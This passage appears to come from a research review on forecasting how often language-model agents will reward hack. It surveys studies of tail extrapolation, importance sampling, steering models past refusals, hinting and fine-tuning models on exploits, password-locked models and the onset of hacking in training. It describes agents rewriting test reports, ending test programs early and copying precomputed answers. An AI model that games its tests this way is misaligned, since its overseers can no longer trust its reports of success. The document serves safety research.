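Jones and colleagues ran the closest test to reward hacking, in which they estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. They drew 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where few prompts had produced the behavior. Their forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Sampling 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 rollouts. The fit also needs ten tasks with non-zero estimates, so it can't be made if the policy hacks on none of the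 tasks.

### From more prompts to a stronger model

Jones and colleagues forecast how one fixed model will behave on more prompts, not how a stronger model will behave. They tested several Claude models, but fitted each separately and didn't use one model's results to predict another's behavior.

Applying the forecast to a stronger model requires assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, or that they change from model to model in a way that can be extrapolated. They will probably change if the stronger model has had more reinforcement learning, because training makes any hack that earns reward more probable. A forecaster could fit $a$ and $b$ at several checkpoints and extend the trend, but this adds a second extrapolation to the first. It also fails for a capability-gated exploit, which the weak model has zero probability of producing, because there is then no tail to extrapolate.

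The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where the distributions differ. Developers tend to give stronger agents harder tasks, and Thaman found higher exploit rates on harder tasks. A change of prompts can make forecasts much less accurate even when the model stays the same. In one experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), testing only the mildest kind of prompt and deploying on the others more than quadrupled the forecast's squared error.

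### Why the forecast runs too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum, whose paper first appeared as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors of this method come from. They split the forecast minus the true highest score into

$$T + C - G,$$

plus a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail.

$T$ is noise from the limited sample. With ten points it is positive on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. This happens because the fit uses a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 test prompts, the method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest score, but the true rarity, averaged on that scale, is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes one in 100 and the true average is one in 105, which is much closer. The scores therefore appear to climb faster with rarity than they do, and the fitted line overshoots. Jones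 and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, with only 34% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability too low. Changing the shares in step 3 could remove this bias, though not the noise.

$C$ depends on whether the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

$G$ is the dangerous term because it always lowers the forecast. It appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one task in 10,000 has a badly broken scorer. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing all such tasks, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only ordinary tasks, even if it fits them well.

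This also happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts about a substance from a single instruction, so their test sets were probably less likely to miss a whole category. Training tasks for coding agents come from many sources and fail in different ways, so they may well be more like the WildChat prompts than those of Jones and colleagues.

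### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast's error. For training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set, which they used to make the forecast, and a large simulated deployment.

They tried this on two problems they built so that the test set would usually miss the worst cases. In the password game, a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which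 makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the probability of a leak, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In the other problem, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to do the task well. After Schwarzer and Niekum corrected both forecasts using errors on the training tasks, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the other method.

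A model can also become easier to forecast because it behaves worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard in the password game, the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Forecast accuracy had become a proxy reward, and training improved it in an unwanted way. Their main safeguard ignores any training signal that would make a prompt riskier.

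The risk score covered only the first token, so the model could also have learned to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this at 4 billion parameters by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 with no sign of the leak in the first token. The fine-tuned model never leaked it. The same check would be essential for reward hacking, because a model might stop using the exploits that the risk score covers but keep using others.

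The method's usefulness for predicting a first frontier training run is doubtful, because it needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of training tasks, which the forecaster was trying to avoid collecting. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to help most when developers need many forecasts from small test sets. Further reinforcement learning might also undo the fine-tuning, and they didn't test this.

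### Importance sampling

A different approach is to sample from a policy that hacks often and correct for the difference. Let $\pi$ be the policy under study and $q$ another policy that produces the same hacks more often. Write $H(a) = 1$ if output $a$ is a hack and 0 otherwise. The hack rate of $\pi$ on task $x$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,H(a) = \sum_a q(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{q(a \mid x)}\,H(a).$$

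The right-hand side is an average over outputs of $q$, so the forecaster can estimate it by importance sampling. The forecaster draws $k$ outputs from $q$, gives each hack the weight $\pi(a \mid x)/q(a \mid x)$ and each honest output the weight 0, and divides the total weight by $k$. The estimate is correct on average if $q$ can produce every hack that $\pi$ can.

Much depends on $q$. In an invented example, the policy $\pi$ has two hacks, A and B, with a total hack rate of one in 10,000.

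| | Probability under $\pi$ | Under a good $q$ | Under a poor $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Hack B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.01% |

With the good $q$, both hacks have a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of the 500 samples are hacks, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is under 5% of that rate. Sampling directly from $\pi$ would take about five million rollouts to be as precise.

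The poor $q$ hacks just as often, but almost always with A. Each A has a weight of 0.00004, so 250 of them in 500 samples give an estimate of 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. The samples have a 95% chance of containing no B, and nothing in the data then shows that anything is missing. In the other 5% of tests, a single B with a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 16 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but a forecaster who runs the test once will usually get an underestimate.

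Besides hacking often, $q$ must use each exploit in roughly the same proportion as $\pi$ does. A forecaster who builds $q$ around a known exploit will tend to miss the others.

Long outputs cause a similar problem. The weight of an output is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the ratio is typically 0.99 per token, a 1,000-token output has a weight of about 0.00004, and an agent's rollout can be far longer. Most samples then add almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few samples with large weights that may never be drawn.

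Causing many severe failures on purpose may also be dangerous, even during a test, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. After the attack on Hugging Face, someone might reasonably hesitate to make a capable agent hack more often just to measure its normal rate of hacking.

### When no example turns up

Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find a $q$ that produces the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem, estimating how often a model given random inputs will have a particular token as its top choice for the next token. Their models had only one to four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, while Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities.

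An alternative to importance sampling is to fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimate the rare event's probability from the tail. This can give an estimate above zero even without any examples of the event. In tests, it beat direct sampling but did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such fits tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the activations have heavy tails and aren't as independent as the method assumes. The approach is unlikely to work on an agent's exploits soon, since "the agent hacked its test" is a much more complicated event than the choice of one token.

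### Steering a model towards the behavior

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to realistic outputs. The study used 313 harmful requests and five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Most of the models looked safe when sampled only once per request. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

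To build $q$, Angell and colleagues added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which made it less likely to refuse. They then brought $q$ closer to the original model, either by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token or by having the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model finish. Switching early limits how much the weights vary, because the ratio is exactly 1 for every token after the switch. This should work well for refusals, which usually come at the start of an answer, but it may help less with an agent that starts cheating only after hours of failed honest attempts.

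They chose the steering strength and the other settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. This reduction is far smaller than in the invented example above, presumably because the weights of real text vary much more.

These results provide little evidence about accuracy for probabilities below about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and excluded requests where none of those samples were harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with 10,000 samples.

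For a forecaster, the most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. If hack rates are equally sensitive to wording, a precise estimate for one version of a task won't predict the rate for another.

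They could predict the worst case among new requests by estimating the probability for many wordings. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested requests with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The prediction worked well when they tested 30% of the rephrased requests and predicted the other 70%. But they split the requests randomly, so versions of the same request probably fell in both groups, making this easier than predicting entirely new requests.

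The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues limited their experiments to single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but haven't tested those formulas.

### Extrapolating between two models

In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant of the model, but replace the weights with a fitted line. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities:

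$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha \cdot \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{logits}_{\text{variant}}.$$

The blend is the variant at $\alpha = 0$ and the original model at $\alpha = 1$. They measure how often the blend shows the behavior at values of $\alpha$ where the behavior is still common. Once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in $\alpha$, so they extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

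Suppose the rate is 32% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 10% at 0.6 and 3.2% at 0.7. The line then predicts 0.1% for the original model. With 100 rollouts at $\alpha = 0.7$, the forecaster expects about three hits, but one or six wouldn't be surprising. One hit would lower the forecast to about 0.007%, and six would raise it to about 0.45%. Pernice and Aranguri use more closely spaced values of $\alpha$, which reduces this noise, but the forecast still depends on the line staying straight outside the measured range.

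The post tests the method on harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, using a variant of the model with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. The test takes requests that the original model never complied with in 100 rollouts and predicts which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts refers to how well the method separates those requests from the rest. This depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method could overestimate every rate by a factor of 100 and still get a perfect score. The headline result therefore doesn't establish that the method can estimate rates equally accurately with 30 times fewer rollouts.

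The method also beat importance sampling on this test, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the variant, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used to bring $q$ closer to the original model. Importance sampling might have done better with those adjustments.

To use either method for reward hacking, a forecaster needs a variant of the model that hacks often, such as one fine-tuned on examples of the exploit. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried importance sampling on exploits, using reasoning interpolation (explained in the next section). It found that the method measured an exploit's probability poorly early in training but helped predict when a model was on track to learn the exploit.

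## Giving weak models hints and handicapping strong ones

A weak model may never use an exploit because it doesn't think of it, can't carry it out, or isn't willing to, and its hack rate is zero in each case. A forecaster can separate these explanations by changing what the models know or can do. Giving a weak model a hint about the exploit tests whether it can and will use it. The forecaster can also handicap a strong model by removing an ability, such as long reasoning. If the hacks then stop, they probably depended on that ability. The forecaster can also use the handicapped version to predict the full model's hack rate and check the prediction immediately.

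### Describing the exploit in the prompt

The simplest hint is a description of the exploit in the model's prompt. A hack rate has three factors (idea, ability and choice). A neutral description raises $p_{\text{idea}}$ to about 1, and an instruction to use the exploit raises both $p_{\text{idea}}$ and $p_{\text{choose}}$ to about 1. The table gives invented results for one weak model.

| Prompt | What the hack rate measures | Result |
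|---|---|---|
| No mention of the exploit | $p_{\text{idea}} \cdot p_{\text{can}} \cdot p_{\text{choose}}$ | 0 of 1,000 rollouts |
| Neutral description | $p_{\text{can}} \cdot p_{\text{choose}}$ | 12% |
| Instruction to use it | $p_{\text{can}}$ | 40% |

Dividing 12% by 40% gives a $p_{\text{choose}}$ of 30%. The clean test rules out hack rates above about 0.3%, so $p_{\text{idea}}$ is at most 0.3% / 12%, or 2.5%. Suppose a stronger model has the same $p_{\text{choose}}$, but thinks of the exploit in half of its rollouts and can carry it out 90% of the time. Its hack rate will be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 13.5%, which nobody could have predicted from the clean test alone.

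This calculation assumes that the description doesn't affect the model's willingness to hack, but many real prompts do. The prompts in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reveal more and more about a planted flaw, but they also forbid hacking, so the resulting hacking rates measure obedience more than ability. Most models hacked less as the prompts revealed more, presumably because the ban became more specific. Gemini, however, hacked more often under a general ban (59.8% of runs) than under no ban (47.7%), and it still hacked in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder it must not read.

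Reinforcement learning can lead a model to reward hack even when its prompt forbids it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about exploits and then trained them on coding tasks where those exploits worked. Two later studies repeated this with open models. In one, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. The prompt described three ways to make the tests report success, and its five versions ranged from a request to hack to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned" AIs would do so. Under every version, almost all the programs that passed were eventually hacks. The bans delayed hacking and reduced it modestly.

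The other replication, from the UK AI Security Institute, is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026). They described the exploits to four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and told the models not to use them. All four learned to hack under most training settings, so a hinted model that behaves well before reinforcement learning may still hack after it. When they compared hints on one model, detailed descriptions in English led to hacking more consistently than ready-made code or subtle clues did.

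How much work a hint leaves to the model affects when the model starts hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the prompt leaked the answer to each problem, either directly or as a short calculation. With the direct leak, reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Longer calculations slowed this down, but every version eventually reached a similar reward. Someone who stopped the slower runs early would have underestimated what the model could learn to exploit.

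### Showing a model examples of the exploit

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also tested examples as hints. They showed 14 other models the passing programs of an agent that had learned to hack, and the models then wrote programs for new tasks. In a separate experiment, the hacking agent wrote a plan for each task in ordinary language, and another model turned the plan into code. The results below come from using a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the hacking agent, which mostly hacked by changing how the test program reports test results.

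| Model receiving the hint | Hack rate after 3 example programs | After 10 example programs | After a written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | Not tested |

Example programs had almost no effect on the weaker models. The Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all stayed below 1%, so a forecaster who had given examples only to those three would have been badly wrong about Qwen3-235B. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could evidently carry out exploits of this kind, because they did so when given a plan to do so. With example programs, they may have failed to recognize the trick, or recognized it but not copied it.

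The two kinds of hint also rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked far more than Llama after seeing example programs, but less than half as much as Llama after reading plans. Some of the plans probably didn't propose a hack, which would lower the rates in the last column. But every model got its plans from the same planner, so this is unlikely to explain the reversal. A forecaster who tries only example programs could easily conclude that hacking rises with ability, and one who tries only plans could easily conclude that it falls.

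The table's figures for GPT-5.5 cover only its first attempt at each task, when it almost never hacked. When that attempt failed and it could revise the code after seeing the error messages, it hacked in 14.5% of such tasks after three examples and in 24.9% after ten. Failing the tests seems to have led it to use a hint that it had at first ignored.

### Training on documents that describe exploits

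Describing an exploit in the prompt gives the model that information on every task, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Researchers can instead imitate knowledge that a model picks up during its early training by training it on thousands of artificial articles, blog posts and research papers about the exploit.

In an early test at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set claimed that Anthropic's Claude models often hack, and another that they never do. For the largest model, hacking on a set of office-style tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Both sets mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so the difference probably came from what they claimed about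 Claude. Documents like these affect a model's willingness to hack as well as give it the idea, so they can't isolate $p_{\text{idea}}$.

Documents describing Claude as a reward hacker raised the hack rate at every model size except the second largest. They increased reasoning about how to maximize reward at every size, with larger increases in larger models. A forecaster might therefore learn more from the models' reasoning than from their hack rates.

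More serious exploits remained rare. When Hu, Wright and colleagues showed a model grading code with a weakness, it tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on documents about a hacking Claude, and in 0.02% if it had not. Realistic further training reduced the rate to about zero. This is only partly reassuring. In another experiment, they trained models to be helpful and then placed them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. The models trained on the documents then sought reward much more often than the others, although the helpfulness training had left almost no sign of this tendency.

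Golechha and colleagues trained their four models on about 70,000 documents that covered the three exploits from the Anthropic study. After this training, the models mentioned the exploits in 25 to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0 to 7%. But knowing about the exploits hardly ever led the models to use them on coding tasks when the prompt didn't mention them.

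In the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to hack without any hint in the prompt, and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers added the description to the prompt, all four models learned to hack. GPT-OSS could therefore use the exploits, and it most likely failed to learn them earlier because it sampled them too rarely for training to reinforce. The difference may be due to prior training rather than model family, because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training before they read the documents, while the Olmo models had not yet been trained as assistants.

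Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used about 47,000 training documents, which presented the exploits as misaligned behaviour. After reinforcement learning, all four of their models hacked. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the test report, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked later and less often. A test on one of these models would have predicted that the others would hack, but not always which exploit they would use.

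They also trained agents with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. Other models that saw these agents' programs hacked in at most about 2% of cases. This suggests that both ingredients are necessary, but the evidence is indirect because it measures how often other models copied a hack, not how often the agents themselves hacked.

### Fine-tuning on examples, and why the model family matters

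Fine-tuning on worked examples of hacks is a stronger hint than a prompt or a document. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI used this kind of fine-tuning to compare Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. It trained each model on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested it on 13 other types. Every problem's text contained clues that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

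| Model after fine-tuning | New exploits used when told to look for them | When not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally able to use new exploits, but only GPT-OSS did so regularly without being told. Dividing the second column by the first gives an estimate of how often each model both notices and chooses an exploit it can use, which is about 70% for GPT-OSS and less than 15% for Qwen. A forecaster using Qwen to predict GPT-OSS would have been roughly right about its ability but would have underestimated its hack rate by a factor of at least five.

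The difference may also affect training. When EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Not every kind of hint worked on GPT-OSS, which didn't hack after reading documents. A model family that generalizes readily from examples may still respond weakly to descriptions, so it would be unwise to use only one method to rank families by how easily they learn to hack.

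### Reasoning interpolation

Fine-tuning a model on exploits changes the model, and the forecaster wants to know about the original. In 2026, EleutherAI published a method called reasoning interpolation, which uses the fine-tuned copy only as a source of hints:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. EleutherAI calls this copy the donor.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. In EleutherAI's test, about 34% of its answers were still successful exploits, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention.
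3. Copy the first few words of that reasoning into the original model's reasoning, and let the original model continue.
4. Estimate the original model's hack rate by importance sampling. The weight of each hack is the opening's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the donor.

The method needs openings that lead to hacks and that the original model could plausibly have written. Since the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, the donor should still reason much like the original. EleutherAI compared this donor's openings with those of a donor from another model family (Qwen 3 8B) and with openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. Early in training, five-word openings from the related donor led to hacks in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 3.8% for the Qwen donor's and 0.5% for Claude's. The related donor's openings were also by far the most probable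 under the original model. With 100-word openings, the rates were 18.6%, 3.8% and 0.9%.

For the main test, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b on 14 types of exploit and tracked its use of 10 other types during training. The donor was a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, trained on those 10 types. EleutherAI measured the true rates from about 20,000 attempts without an added opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
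|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also unstable, falling by a factor of 1,000 between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose. The last three exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a true rate but can happen in an estimate when a few samples have very large weights. Nobody could use these estimates to certify that a model's hack rate is below a safe limit.

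The early estimates were low partly because the model's first hacks looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real hacks for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 hacks had no such word in their reasoning, and in these cases the model seems to have written bad code that happened to pass. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 hacks lacked such words. The donor's openings usually include an explicit plan to exploit, so estimates based on them miss the apparently accidental hacks that were most common early on.

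The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%, which happened in 6 of 16 cases. The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where hacking emerged has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 1.00 with openings from the related donor, 0.82 with the Qwen donor's and 0.52 with Claude's. There are 6 × 10 = 60 pairs to compare, so these scores correspond to about 60, 49 and 31 pairs ranked correctly.

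This result is much weaker than a perfect score suggests, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Only two of the ten cases without hacking came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from training on unrelated data. A method that could only tell which kind of training a model had received would get 48 of the 60 pairs right and tie on the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90. The evidence that the slopes can distinguish exploit types within one training run therefore comes from only two cases.

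EleutherAI also used supervised training on examples of hacks, partly because it gives smoother learning curves than reinforcement learning. In a real run, however, a model may discover an exploit late and then learn it quickly. The forecaster would also need to train the donor on examples of the right exploits, and the model may find others. Reasoning interpolation seems worth trying as a warning signal during training, but nobody has yet shown that it works in the settings where it would be needed.

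### Handicapping a strong model

Few experiments have handicapped a strong model and measured its hacking. The closest is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which varied how much models could reason before acting. It used eight settings with exploits that are easy to carry out. In one, a programming problem has a test with a wrong expected answer, and in another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales.

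Overall, all six models hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was small, and for three models the error bars overlapped. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort meant up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,480. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced hacking. In the sales setting, more reasoning led to less hacking by the Claude models and more by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

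A forecast based on the most handicapped versions would have failed. Both Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort, but less at low effort. Someone who had seen only the results for no reasoning and low effort would have concluded that reasoning reduces hacking and predicted a further fall at high effort, where the rate rose instead. Turning reasoning off may change how a model approaches a task, so it may not simply be the lowest level of reasoning effort.

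Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The earlier version can serve as a natural handicapped model, although the two versions differ in more than one ability. Hack rates rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%, so a forecaster who applied one pair's increase to another could be off by a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters even more, since the average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. The earlier models also couldn't hack some of the complicated tasks because they had trouble making progress on them.

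A handicap that makes hacking harder usually makes the honest work harder too, and models tend to hack more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this pattern for most models in games with planted exploits. The two effects of a handicap can even cancel out, as in this invented example where a model tries an exploit only on tasks it can't solve honestly.

| | Full model | Handicapped model |
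|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can't solve honestly | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the exploit works when tried | 90% | 15% |
| Hack rate | 9% | 9% |

The model became six times worse at the exploit under the handicap, but the hack rates alone show no effect. The forecaster should therefore record attempts and successes separately, and measure honest performance under the same handicap.

Taking away a model's access to something is different from taking away an ability. In one of Thaman's office-style tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of precomputed answers and copied them. Once he removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. Across his benchmark, restricting which files agents could read cut exploit rates by 36.9% on its own. This shows how much of the hacking depended on access to those files. But a stronger model might find another way to reach them or use a different exploit, and we can't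 learn which from testing the restricted agent.

An older method trains a strong model to act like a weak one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a 1-billion-parameter one. They tested whether evaluators without the password could recover the hidden ability, but didn't measure reward hacking.

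A forecaster could also use a locked model to test a hint. If the hint makes the locked model hack, the forecaster can remove the lock and check how well that result predicts the full model's behavior. But unlike a truly weak model, a locked model still has the strong model's abilities inside it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one kind of problem could unlock a model's ability on other kinds, so training a locked model on examples of hacks might restore the ability that the lock was meant to remove. Forecasts from locked models would then look more accurate than forecasts from truly weak models.

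### How hints mislead in both directions

A hint can lead a model to hack when it never would have otherwise. GPT-OSS learned to hack when Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt, but not when it had to recall them from documents. A forecast based on the first experiment would have wrongly predicted hacking in the second. This risk is greatest for obscure exploits, which a model may be able to carry out from a description but have almost no chance of finding unaided. Fine-tuning goes further than a hint because it can teach the model a new skill, which the forecaster may mistake for a hidden ability.

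A model that doesn't hack after a hint may still be able to. EleutherAI found at least one exploit that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B didn't use when a prompt told them to look for hacks, but did use after fine-tuning on other exploits. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between a model that shows an ability and one that has it but needs a particular prompt to show it. Their locked models performed badly on ordinary prompts, but a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

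Fine-tuning is a much stronger test of inability than prompting, but it depends on good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the hidden ability, no matter how many examples they used. Reinforcement learning often recovered most of it without good examples, as long as the model's starting attempts were good enough and the researchers could recognize success. So a weak model's failure at an exploit that nobody can yet carry out is still hard to interpret.

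## Predicting when hacking will take over a training run

A hint can show that a model is able to use an exploit, but a developer planning a training run also needs to forecast when hacking will take over. This onset is the training step at which the hack rate first reaches a threshold, such as 50%.

### A simple growth model

Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded hack more common from batch to batch. In the simplest model of this process, every training step multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor. If $p_t$ is the hack rate after $t$ steps, the log-odds then rise by a fixed amount $r$ per step:

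$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + r\,t.$$

The left side is 0 when the hack rate is 50%, which gives

$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, a hack that starts at 1% takes 23 steps to reach 50%. One that starts at one in a million is 10,000 times rarer but takes only three times as long, 69 steps. If the model is right, rarity offers little protection, and a forecaster can predict when a hack will reach 50% from only its starting rate and a value of $r$ from an earlier run.

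### A test on planted keywords

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, contains data for a test that takes little compute. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps, with 128 outputs per step. The prompt never mentioned the word, so the model had to find it by chance, as it would with a hack.

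The predictions in the following table are a separate calculation based on Prime Intellect's published figures. Prime Intellect didn't fit the growth model to these runs. "Forgotten" gives $r = 0.22$ and "midnight" gives 0.23, and their average predicts the onset for the three rarer words.

| Word | Starting rate | Chance that a batch of 128 contains it | Actual steps to 50% | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
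| Forgotten | 7.81% | Almost 100% | 11 | Used to fit $r$ |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 | Used to fit $r$ |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 18% | Over 100 | 28 |

The two common words give nearly the same $r$, but the model predicts onset far too early for the rare words. "Tuesday" was still at 47.7% after 100 steps.

Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. Training can't reinforce a word that doesn't appear in the batch, and at a rate of 0.16% only about one batch in five contains it (by the formula for seeing at least one hack). But the word first appears after only five or six steps on average, so most of the delay must come later. The word is still rare after being reinforced once, so the next few batches will probably lack it too, and growth stays slow until nearly every batch contains it.

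### Why the growth rate isn't constant

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a growth equation for GRPO, the training method that compares rollouts within a group. They divide outputs into two kinds, one of which earns more reward. If the better-rewarded kind is the hack, its rate grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2},$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed. The log-odds then grow at the rate $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $r$ is smaller for rarer hacks. By this formula, a word at 0.16% gains log-odds about a seventh as fast as one at 7.81%. A rare hack gets a larger boost each time it appears, because it stands out more from its group, but this doesn't make up for how seldom it appears.

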